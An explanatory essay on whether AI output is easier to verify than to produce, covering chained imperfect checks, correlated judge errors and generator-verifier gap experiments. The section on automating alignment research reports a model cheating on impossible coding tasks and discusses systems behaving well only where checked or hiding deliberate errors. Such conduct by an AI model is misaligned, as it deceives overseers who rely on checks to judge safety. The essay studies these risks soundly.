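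Critics of the essay replied that "easier than producing" doesn't mean "easy". A refrigerator's hidden faults count against the principle only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Similarly, a parent who doesn't think to check the salt probably wouldn't think of it when writing a plan either. This is a good reply for a family deciding whether to use a model. It is less useful for measuring how good the model is, because a verifier can be better at judging plans than the generator is at writing them and still pass many bad ones.

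According to the discussion under the essay, properly checking a choice of refrigerator would require a test that only the best refrigerator for the buyer's long-term values could pass, and nobody knows how to write one. Another commenter replied that nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for it to be a computational problem, let alone a hard one. A faster computer wouldn't help in either case. Software can be similarly hard to check. In the discussion's example, a customer who receives code from a contractor wants it to have no security holes as well as to work. Anyone can see that a website loads, as Wei says of Instagram, but stating everything the code should do, precisely enough for a program to verify it, could take as much work as writing the code.

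The two sides disagree more sharply when the producer is trying to fool the checker. One participant argues that the halting example matters in this case because the verifier has to cope with any input an adversary might choose. The other side replies that a second AI system can search for the hidden flaw and a person can then confirm it. An objection to this reply is that finding and fixing one flaw after another never proves that none remain. Flaws that are impossible to confirm would also usually go unnoticed, so it isn't reassuring that few people can name one.

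Leike's side therefore depends on somebody pointing out the important flaws and the checker recognising them. Wentworth's side depends on many important flaws escaping even a checker who has help. The examples show that both happen, but not how often. Researching a random sample of household goods would give some evidence, though a participant in the discussion expects it to be very costly.

### One correct answer or many

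Chandak and colleagues make part of this argument more precise by imagining perfect solvers for different tasks. If a perfect solver for one task can also do a second, the first task is at least as hard as the second.

One argument compares verifying an answer with choosing one from a list. A perfect verifier can always choose the correct option by checking each one, but a perfect chooser can't always verify, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct. If it were asked to pick a nut-free dinner from four that all contain nuts, it would have no right answer to give. Choosing from a list is therefore easier in principle than checking a single answer on its own. Experiments are needed to find out how well multiple-choice tests predict free writing.

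Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer, such as 17 times 23. A system that always produces the correct answer can check any proposed answer by working out 391 and comparing the two, so checking is no harder than producing, apart from the comparison. A system that always checks correctly can find the answer by trying possibilities until one passes, but the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

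Showing that checking is no harder than producing doesn't show that it is easier. If the family asks for the cheapest plan that meets its requirements, adding up the prices is quick, but confirming that no cheaper plan exists may require repeating the whole search. The argument also assumes a producer that never makes mistakes. Language models make mistakes at both tasks, so the argument can't be used to predict which one a particular model does better.

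The first part of the argument fails when a task has many correct answers. A perfect producer's dinner plan is only one reference plan, so a candidate that differs from it may still be good. Producing also gets easier as the share of correct answers grows. If a fraction p of all possible answers is correct, random guessing takes 1/p attempts on average to find a correct one, provided that a verifier can recognise it.

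Chandak and colleagues compare a large set of correct answers to a big dartboard, which is easier to hit, but it can be hard to say exactly where its edge is. One of their examples asks for two networks with different structures. A producer can just give them different numbers of links, while a checker might receive two networks with the same number of links and have to compare them in detail. But a large set of correct answers doesn't always make checking hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and looking at the last digit is enough to recognise one.

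Open-ended plans usually mix both kinds of requirement. The 90-euro limit has a clear boundary, so code can check any plan against it. The 30-minute limit is less clear because cooking time depends on the cook. A generator can stay well within it by choosing a 15-minute omelette, but a verifier has to judge whatever plan it receives, including one with a curry that takes a practised cook 28 minutes and a beginner 40. Similarly, a generator can avoid nuts by choosing lentil soup, but a verifier may have to judge a sauce whose label warns of possible traces.

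A verifier could reject every borderline case. That works well for filtering, where a family needs only one good plan and can ask for another if the first is rejected, but it can distort scores. Suppose two generators each write 50 good plans out of 100. All of the first generator's good plans are clear cases, while 20 of the second's are borderline. A verifier that rejects every bad or borderline plan would give them pass rates of 50% and 30%, even though they wrote equally many good plans, and generating more plans would not correct the comparison.

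### When nobody can afford to find out later

AI companies and researchers hope to use AI systems to do alignment research, and Leike argues in his talk that this research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. Being wrong about this could be very harmful, since people might rely on a flawed result when deciding whether a powerful system is safe.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work came about. Adding up the prices in a dinner plan is output-focused, while trusting the plan because an experienced dietitian wrote it is process-focused.

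Most real judgments rely on both the output itself and beliefs about who produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a detailed story. If Bob were far more intelligent, the same story would be weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs that the employee hid on purpose. This is one reason a verifier's error rates can differ between generators.

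One argument for optimism is that if human researchers could solve alignment on their own, they must be able to recognise good alignment research, so they should be able to recognise it when an AI system produces it. Carlsmith replies that researchers usually have good reason to think their colleagues are honestly trying to do good work. They may not have that evidence about an AI system, so they would need a stronger check on its output.

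Splitting the evaluation into smaller questions may not be enough to let non-experts do it. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory by dividing the work into subtasks. The family's questions are easy to divide because each part, such as whether a dinner needs an oven, makes sense without expert knowledge.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that experiments or mathematics can test. People have a good record of judging such work, but a poorer one in areas such as philosophy, where they mostly have to think the arguments through. Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve evaluation of the rest. For example, researchers could train a system on easy problems and check its work on harder ones, to predict how it will behave on problems too hard for them to check. This works only if good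 behaviour on checkable work carries over to uncheckable work, so it fails if the system deliberately behaves well only where people can check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated alignment could fail even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Lacking clear criteria isn't enough on its own, since people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't write down a rule for it. An example of flawed judgement is that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, without supporting evidence.

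The argument centers on two such tasks. Researchers can't safely give an advanced system the opportunity to cause serious harm, so the first task is to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they reveal about whether it would. The second is to combine many results that may share the same assumptions. Even if each result is correct, the overall conclusion could be far too confident.

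Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to spot in AI-generated research than in human research, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. Some current failures are easier to see, and the paper cites Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat 45% of the time on a set of impossible coding tasks. They worry that similar failures will be harder to detect in work that has no clear test.

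Their argument depends on human judgement remaining systematically wrong on some essential tasks, even with AI help, and on later experience not revealing the mistake in time. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because of experiments and a better theory, but people who wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe may deploy it before they discover the error. Carlsmith shares the concern about irreversible mistakes, but puts more hope in using testable research to improve the evaluation methods first. Bowkis and colleagues also consider such methods worth developing, but argue that existing ones have no good way to combine results with related errors, and that nobody can directly check whether good performance on easier tasks has carried over to the ones that matter.

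## What chaining imperfect checks does to errors

A family that doesn't trust a single check for nuts can run it again or add a second judge. At best, each extra check removes most of the bad plans that the earlier ones missed. At worst, the second check misses the same bad plans as the first and only removes some good ones.

### The odds rule

Let t be the chance that a check passes a good candidate (one minus the false-rejection rate) and f the chance that it passes a bad one (the false-acceptance rate). Suppose a model writes 1,000 dinner plans and 200 of them are good, a base rate of 20%. An LLM judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 passes 180 of the good plans and 240 of the 800 bad ones. Precision is 180 out of 420, or 43%.

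A second check with the same rates, making errors independently of the first, would pass 90% of the remaining good plans and 30% of the remaining bad ones. That would leave 162 good plans and 72 bad ones, a precision of 69%. A third such check would leave about 146 good and 22 bad, raising precision to 87%.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of good plans per bad plan. The odds start at 200 to 800, or 1/4. Each check multiplies the number of good plans by t and the number of bad plans by f, so it multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 3 here. After k checks:

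$$\text{odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{t}{f}\right)^k$$

Three checks give 1/4 × 27 = 6.75 good plans per bad one, which is the 87% again.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves this rule with Bayes' theorem and derives some consequences. If t equals f, the check is useless. If t is smaller than f, the family should do the opposite of what the check indicates. If t is larger, enough independent checks can bring precision arbitrarily close to 100%, and the number needed grows slowly as the target rises. In the dinner example, 99% takes six checks and 99.9% takes eight.

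The cost is recall. Three checks keep 73% of the good plans, six keep 53% and eight keep 43%.

Precision depends on the ratio t/f, so a strict check can be a better filter than a lenient one even if it rejects many good candidates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists one LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a maths benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, a ratio of about 2.5. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, a ratio of about 30. At a base rate of 20%, one pass through the strict verifier would give a precision of 88% and keep 61% of the good candidates, while three independent passes through the lenient one would give 80% and keep 59%. The rates come from different test sets, so this comparison only illustrates the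 arithmetic.

If a plan's only fault is Friday's cashew pesto, only one of the family's 15 questions, the one about nuts on Friday, counts as a check in this rule. The correct answer to the other 14 is yes, so they pass the plan about as often as they pass a good one, and their t/f is about 1. A budget question lets the pipeline catch another kind of fault, but doesn't make it better at catching nuts.

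### When every check misses the same plans

Suppose one bad plan in ten has a romesco sauce as its only fault, and the judge always passes these plans because it fails to account for the almonds that romesco usually contains. It passes each of the other bad plans with probability 0.222 per check. Over all bad plans, the first check has f = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 ≈ 0.3, as before, so testing a single check would not reveal any difference.

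The difference appears when the family repeats the check:

| Checks | Good plans left | Bad plans left (independent mistakes) | Precision | Bad plans left (shared blind spot) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 43% | 240 | 43% |
| 2 | 162 | 72 | 69% | 116 | 58% |
| 3 | 146 | 22 | 87% | 88 | 62% |
| 4 | 131 | 6 | 95% | 82 | 62% |
| 5 | 118 | 2 | 98% | 80 | 59% |

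With the blind spot, precision peaks at 62.4% after three checks, drops to 61.6% after four and keeps falling. After 22 checks it would be slightly below 20%, so the family would have better odds picking one of the original 1,000 plans at random.

This happens because the checks change which bad plans are left. The first check removes 560 bad plans, none of them with romesco, so the romesco plans go from a tenth of the bad plans to a third. After three checks they are 91% of the bad plans. The share of remaining bad plans that pass therefore rises from 30% at the first check to 48% at the second, 76% at the third and 93% at the fourth. Each check passes 90% of the good plans that reach it, so the fourth is the first to remove a larger share of the good plans than of the bad ones, which lowers precision.

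The decline also depends on how the judge treats good plans. In the table, it rejects a random tenth of them at each check. If it rejected the same tenth every time, perhaps because it misclassifies butternut squash as a nut, the first check would remove 20 good plans and later checks would remove none. Precision would climb to 69% and stay there. Even a judge that never rejected a good plan couldn't get above 71%, because the 80 romesco plans would pass every check along with the 200 good ones.

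### How long plans lose more good candidates

A pipeline can also lose good plans without repeating any check, because a plan has many items and all of them must pass. Suppose the item-level check wrongly rejects 3% of good dinners. All seven dinners in a good plan pass with probability $0.97^7$, or 81%, so the pipeline loses 19% of good plans. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of good dinners, the pipeline loses 30% of good plans. The pipeline loses no more than 5% of good plans only if the check wrongly rejects at most 0.7% of good dinners.

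These figures assume that mistakes on different dinners are independent. Aksu gives limits that hold without this assumption for any series of stages that must all succeed. With a 3% error rate and seven dinners, the loss is between 3% and 21%. It is 3% if the mistakes always fall in the same plans, and 21% if no plan has more than one. Shared mistakes therefore do less damage here than when the family repeats a check to catch more bad plans.

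The number of items can distort comparisons between generators. Suppose two generators write equally good how-to procedures, but one uses five steps and the other ten. With a 3% false-rejection rate per step, the check would pass 86% of the first generator's good procedures and only 74% of the second's.

The same loss occurs when one item must pass several different checks. For *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that check citations, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) looked up each citation's title in three databases. Accepting a citation only if all three had it would have rejected 72.9% of the valid citations, because each database is missing many real papers. Accepting it if any one of them had it would have rejected only 4.9%. But this looser rule caught just 25.1% of the faulty citations, down from 83.5% under the strict one, partly because many faulty citations give a real title with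 the wrong authors or venue.

### A theorem about partly shared mistakes

Real checks usually fall somewhere between fully independent mistakes and a perfect blind spot. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends the odds rule to cover the cases in between. The main change is to give every candidate its own chance of passing a check. Call this chance α for a bad candidate and β for a good one. A bad candidate then passes k checks with probability $\alpha^k$, and the share of all bad candidates that pass is the average of $\alpha^k$ over them. The same reasoning applies to good candidates, so:

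$$\text{odds after } k \text{ checks} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{\text{average of } \beta^k}{\text{average of } \alpha^k}$$

If every bad candidate has α = f and every good one has β = t, this reduces to the odds rule. In the romesco example, α is 1 for a tenth of the bad plans and 0.222 for the rest, and β is 0.9 for every good plan.

Comparing the odds before and after another check shows that it raises precision only if surviving good candidates are more likely to pass it than surviving bad ones. The average pass rates over all candidates, t for good ones and f for bad ones, determine whether this holds only for the first check.

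Han also works out where a very long chain ends up. Only candidates with a pass chance close to 1 survive many checks, so the outcome depends on how common such candidates are among the good and the bad. Han assumes that no candidate passes with certainty and that the density of candidates near a pass chance of 1 is proportional to $(1-x)^{b-1}$, where x is the pass chance. A larger b means fewer candidates that almost always pass. There are three regimes:

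| Regime | Condition | Precision in a long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Help | b is larger for bad candidates | Approaches 100% |
| Plateau | b is the same for both | Levels off below 100% |
| Harm | b is larger for good candidates | Eventually falls towards zero |

Even in the first regime, extra checks help less than the odds rule predicts. In one of Han's examples, half the candidates are good, the checks never reject a good one, and they pass 30% of bad ones on average. The correlation between two verdicts on the same bad candidate is 0.3. After five checks, the odds rule predicts that 0.24% of the accepted candidates are bad, but the true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times the prediction. After ten checks, the true figure is about 3,000 times the prediction.

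In another example, which shows the harm regime, half the candidates are again good, and a check passes 67% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones on average. Precision is 69% after one check, peaks at 79% after five, and falls to 75% after ten and 62% after twenty. It falls because candidates that almost always pass are more common among bad candidates than good ones. The odds rule predicts a precision of 98% after five checks and almost 100% after ten.

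Some bad plans in the romesco example always pass, so it doesn't meet the conditions for the three regimes, but the formula still applies. If every good candidate has the same chance of passing, below 1, and some bad candidates have a higher chance, a long enough chain always does harm. *UQ* also found lower precision with five rounds of checking than with three, though this alone doesn't establish the cause.

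The theorem assumes that, for any given candidate, every check has the same chance of passing it and the verdicts are independent. These assumptions fit asking the same judge the same question several times, or asking several judges with the same weaknesses, but not a pipeline that checks for nuts, then cooking time, then the budget. Han acknowledges that checks of different kinds would need a model with a separate pass chance for each.

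The bad candidates must also be the generator's own mistakes, because a judge may easily spot errors that a researcher planted and still miss the ones that a similar model tends to make. Finally, Han tested the methods only on simulated data, so we can't tell from this work which regime a real judge of dinner plans is in.

False rejections affect precision even if a system keeps generating candidates until one passes. Han suggests that they only waste effort in this case, but the formula for precision includes β, and retrying doesn't remove it. A family that keeps asking for new plans until one passes four romesco-blind checks gets a good plan 61.6% of the time, compared with 62.4% if it stops at three checks, and the difference comes entirely from false rejections.

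### Evidence that judges share mistakes

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes the finding that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

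A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If the models had made independent mistakes, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair.

The number of effective votes comes from a standard formula in survey statistics. If n judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes vary about as much as those of this many independent judges:

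$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

This number describes majority votes, so it can't simply replace k in the odds rule. Cases where all the judges agreed more closely resemble a chain in which every check must pass. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli puts the expected rate for independent judges at about 0.02%.

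Ambiguous pairs, on which the models may be sharing a reasonable reading and not a mistake, probably explain some of the result but not most of it. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine models still had only 2.7 effective votes. When Kohli's simulation of independent judges accounted for how much people disagreed about each pair, this explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with a finer measure of disagreement.

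The result was similar on two other sets of sentence pairs and on a task of choosing the better of two answers, where the nine models had 2.0 effective votes. All of these tasks require picking from a few options. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken. Current models judging whole plans may share more or fewer mistakes.

Kim and colleagues provide evidence from a task closer to item-level checking. Twelve language models judged 1,119 citations, 606 of them faulty, without looking anything up. Requiring approval from all twelve would reject 99.5% of the faulty citations but also 88.1% of the valid ones. Even more valid citations would have been rejected if the models' mistakes had not overlapped heavily. Multiplying their separate acceptance rates predicts that all twelve would approve less than 1% of the valid citations, but they approved 11.9%.

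About 24 of the 513 valid citations (4.7%) were rejected by at least eleven of the twelve models. If the models made mistakes independently, this would happen to only a few valid citations in a million. Agreement among eleven models is therefore weaker evidence that a citation is fake than it seems. The models' false acceptances also overlapped, with about three faulty citations getting past all twelve.

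Shared mistakes can also get into the benchmark's own labels. An audit found 52 real papers that the original labels had marked as faulty. Kim and colleagues gave these to three language models, mixed with 80 made-up or incorrect citations from real documents. The majority verdict was right on 97.5% of the faulty citations but only 32.7% of the real papers. The 52 papers are a hard sample because the original labels had already got them wrong, and the test counted "uncertain" as a rejection. Still, a panel of these models would have confirmed most of the labelling errors.

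### Making checks more independent

Kohli tried several easy ways to make the nine judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels, and adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Using models from different developers helped only a little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. So CHASE's use of two verifiers from different companies probably gives less protection than it seems to.

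A better approach is to give the checks different evidence. Aksu proves that combining checks that all read the same evidence can't beat the best single decision possible from that evidence. Ten judges who see only the word "romesco" all have to rely on what they remember about the sauce, but a check that reads the ingredients on the jar has new information. Suppose the family replaces the third check in the romesco example with a label check that has the same error rates (t = 0.9 and f = 0.3) but makes unrelated mistakes. Precision after three checks would then be 81% instead of 62%.

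HALLMARK includes a system that chains two checks. The first, a program called bibtex-updater, compares each citation with records in several databases. It decides about four fifths of the citations itself and sends the rest to a language model that can look things up. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second check, the system rejected 99.0% of the faulty citations and 3.7% of the valid ones. On its own, without lookups, the same model rejected 91.6% of the faulty citations and 16.1% of the valid ones. The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat the system's result as an upper limit on what such a system can do.

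New evidence helps only if it can change the verdict. Kim and colleagues also put bibtex-updater's findings into GPT-5.1's prompt and let the model decide. On citations with the wrong authors, the program alone caught 98.5% and GPT-5.1 alone caught 44.8%, but the combination caught only 47.8%. The model often dismissed mismatches the program found. For the family, this is a reason to let the label check reject a plan directly instead of having a judge weigh its result.

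Checks that all read the parsed table share any mistake the parser made, so at least one should read the original plan.

An evaluator can also measure how much two checks overlap by running both on a set of the generator's own bad plans, identified by some reliable method. In the romesco example, each check passes 30% of the bad plans. If the checks were independent, both would pass 9% of them, but both pass 14.4%, which is a correlation of 0.26. Han shows that two verdicts per candidate are enough to estimate the correlation between repeated checks.

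Finding out how many bad plans would pass every time is much harder. Han simulated one judge that passed a fixed tenth of the bad candidates every time and another that passed the same tenth 97% of the time. With five verdicts per candidate, the two judges looked almost identical, and telling them apart took 50. Both kinds of measurement need repeating when the generator changes, especially if it has adapted to the checks.

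## Experiments on whether models judge better than they produce

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. A model with a large gap could write several dinner plans and then pick out the good ones itself. Since 2023, some experiments have found a large gap, some have found almost none, and others have found that models produce answers better than they judge them. The results differ partly because researchers measured different things.

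### Early experiments

In an early study, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model agrees with its own answers. They give the example of ChatGPT, which answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Asking a model only whether its answer is correct is a poor test of consistency, because a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. On some tasks, the researchers therefore asked the model for both right and deliberately wrong answers, then checked whether it accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. On others, the model had to choose between two texts in random order. A model that ignored the content would score about 50% on both kinds of task.

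GPT-4's verdicts agreed with its own answers an average of 76% of the time over five tasks, and GPT-3.5's agreed 79% of the time. GPT-4's agreement was 95% on trivia questions but only 62% on puzzles that involve changing one number in a sum to reach a target. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, only on its answers and verdicts that agreed with each other. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate.

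Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A model that didn't know cashews were nuts could write a meal plan with cashew pesto, approve it as nut-free and be perfectly consistent. When an answer and a verdict disagree, the score also doesn't show which is wrong.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue and summarising. The models wrote answers, which human raters judged for correctness, and also tried to pick the reference answer from a list. On 10 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse at choosing them. Both models did so on seven.

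The paradox is that models judge worse than a person who writes equally well would. It doesn't imply that models write better than they judge. In the study's image tests, the models were more accurate at choosing images than at generating them. West and colleagues still counted this as support, because people chose more accurately than the models did and presumably couldn't have made such good pictures.

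When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article, its accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options. It scored 100% when they were on unrelated topics and 19% when they contained subtle errors, while people stayed accurate on both. Models also made mistakes about their own writing. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then said that the friends had sketched only one design.

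*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored generating and judging on the same scale. A model answered each question four times, and its generation score was the score of one answer chosen at random. The model then saw all four answers and picked the one it judged best, and the score of that answer was its discrimination score. If judging is easier for the model than producing, the discrimination score should be higher.

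Models' scores for judging answers were usually not much higher than their scores for producing them. The researchers tested 14 models on maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, and counted a statistically significant gain in only 2 of 56 tests. Both were on trivia, where LLaMA-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. The average change on trivia was a loss of 1.0 points, but it would have been a gain of 0.2 without LLaMA-2-7B, which lost 16.9 points. About a quarter of that model's choices weren't valid option numbers.

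These results only weakly support the claim that judging gives no advantage. GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and the base version of LLaMA-3-70B scored higher at choosing in all 11 of their tests, though by small margins. There may also have been little to gain from choosing. Suppose 100 families each receive four dinner plans. For 70 families all four plans are good, for 20 none are, and for the other 10 exactly two are. A random pick is good 75% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 80%. A judge that chose well for seven of the 10 families with mixed plans would reach 77%, two points better than a random pick.

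Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong options easier to spot. On trivia, they replaced wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, and on maths problems they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Choosing improved relative to generating on both tasks, and on trivia it was now far ahead. So these models could judge answers when the mistakes were obvious, but the mistakes they made themselves were usually harder to spot.

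### Four gaps from one verifier

The choice of calculation can change a gap's size and even its direction. Take the earlier verifier that accepted 10 of 13 good dinner plans and 15 of 87 bad ones, so that 82 of its 100 verdicts were right. Here are four ways to calculate its advantage:

| Calculation | Result (points) |
|---|---|
| Verifier's accuracy minus the generator's success rate | 82 − 13 = 69 |
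| Verifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of rejecting everything | 82 − 87 = −5 |
| Average of its accuracy on good plans and on bad plans, minus a coin toss | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Share of good plans among those accepted, minus the share among all plans | 40 − 13 = 27 |

The first calculation is the most misleading because a verifier that rejected everything would have a gap of 74 points, larger than the real verifier's. A raw gap on a hard benchmark such as *UQ* can mislead in the same way.

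Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for such trivial strategies. If α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, their corrected score is:

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept a right answer}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject a wrong answer}) - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

The last term is the accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict, so a verifier gets credit only for accuracy above that. The second and third rows of the table use this formula, with α at 0.87 and 0.5. The first row uses a gap without this correction, which Davidson and colleagues also define for a model that judges its own answers.

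*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the fourth row the verification gain. It suits a family choosing a plan, because both numbers are shares of good plans. It also shows that the verifier is useful even though its score in the second row is negative. An evaluator should report the gain with the base rate and the verifier's two error rates, all measured on the generator's own plans.

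### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three classes of gap. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A computational gap arises when solutions are easier to check than to find, and an aesthetic gap arises when people can recognise quality they can't produce, as with many readers of Shakespeare. A dinner plan involves all three: knowing that romesco usually contains almonds, finding seven dinners that fit the budget, and making the menu appealing.

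The researchers studied the factual kind because they could control what a model had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that the medicine Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on these sentences. During training, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

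The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. More training closed the gap between the two abilities in most cases, but Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. A model's gap can therefore be small at one point in training and large later.

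After training on an updated fact, models gave the new answer instead of the old one, but they confirmed both as correct. The new training data did not indicate that the old answer was wrong. For example, a model trained on a sauce's new recipe, which adds almonds, might include almonds when asked for the ingredients but still approve the old, nut-free list.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither recall nor verify the answer. With more coverage, they could verify it but often couldn't recall it, and with the most coverage they could do both. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between verification and recall.

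For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the final score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for an average of 84%. The raw difference is 34 points, but random guessing gets 50% on the verification questions and almost never gets a final score right. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, verification scores 68 and recall about 50, a gap of roughly 18 points.

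Refusals can also inflate the gap between judging and producing. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, declined most of the recall questions on less-covered topics but still judged proposed answers. Counting each refusal as a failure lowers its generation score, even though declining may be the best response when a model can't answer correctly.

### Valid answers that a model rarely gives

Some researchers measure generation by the probability a model assigns to an answer, rather than by having the model write one. This can create a gap between generation and verification where there is no real disagreement. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good verifier should accept both, but a model will say "helium" far more often. Similarly, "heart attack" is more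 common than its synonym "myocardial infarction".

Their correction compares the probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a correct one with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. These invented numbers show how it works:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 30% | 0.3% | 100 |
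| Oganesson | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |

By raw probability, hydrogen ranks above oganesson. By ratio, the two noble gases tie and hydrogen comes last.

Rodriguez and colleagues derive the ratio from a model of a rational speaker who is unsure which answers are valid but never gives one they believe to be wrong. For such a speaker:

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \times r$$

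Here $p_V$ is the probability that the speaker judges the answer valid, and $p_G$ and $p_{G'}$ are the probabilities that the speaker gives it when asked for a right answer and a wrong answer, respectively. The term r reflects how readily the speaker uses the phrase in each case. The researchers set r to 1, which assumes that the speaker favours a common phrase equally whether it is right or wrong. The correction is an approximation because they can't measure r directly and language models aren't rational speakers.

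The correction still removed part of the apparent gap without any training. On a set of instruction-following tasks, raw probability ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. A version of the correction that takes less compute, which subtracts the phrase's general log probability, raised this to 81.0%. It also raised the correlation between the generator's scores and the model's own verdicts from 0.16 to 0.44. On coding tasks with a larger model, this version again improved the ranking but lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the version that prompts the model for a wrong answer raised it to 0.39. The size of the remaining gap therefore depends on which version of the correction is used.

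Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to rank answers in line with their own verdicts, using the corrected scores. This usually improved the ranking further without making the verdicts less accurate. But the tests used fixed sets of responses, so they don't show that a model's first answer to a user would improve.

### Why a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15, without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi, citing this experiment in their survey of verifier errors, report that a verifier's rate of catching wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator grew stronger.

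When Qwen2.5-72B verified maths solutions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The comparison used problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, so a harder set of problems doesn't explain why the stronger model's errors were harder to catch.

If this verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions (an assumed figure), its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 3 for the weak generator, but by only 1.14 for the strong one. Accepted solutions from the strong generator can still be more reliable, because more of its solutions are correct to begin with. If the weak generator is right 50% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 75% of the weak generator's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 91% of the strong generator's.

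Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or never state a final answer. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so every later step fits. In a dinner plan, a weak model might schedule baked salmon for Wednesday and say no oven is needed. A strong one might misread the price of chicken and then add up the whole week correctly. A verifier can find the contradiction by reading the plan, but would need the shop's price list to find the wrong price.

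To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in wrong solutions, and it found fewer in solutions from stronger generators. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since GPT-4.1-mini might also miss more errors in fluent text.

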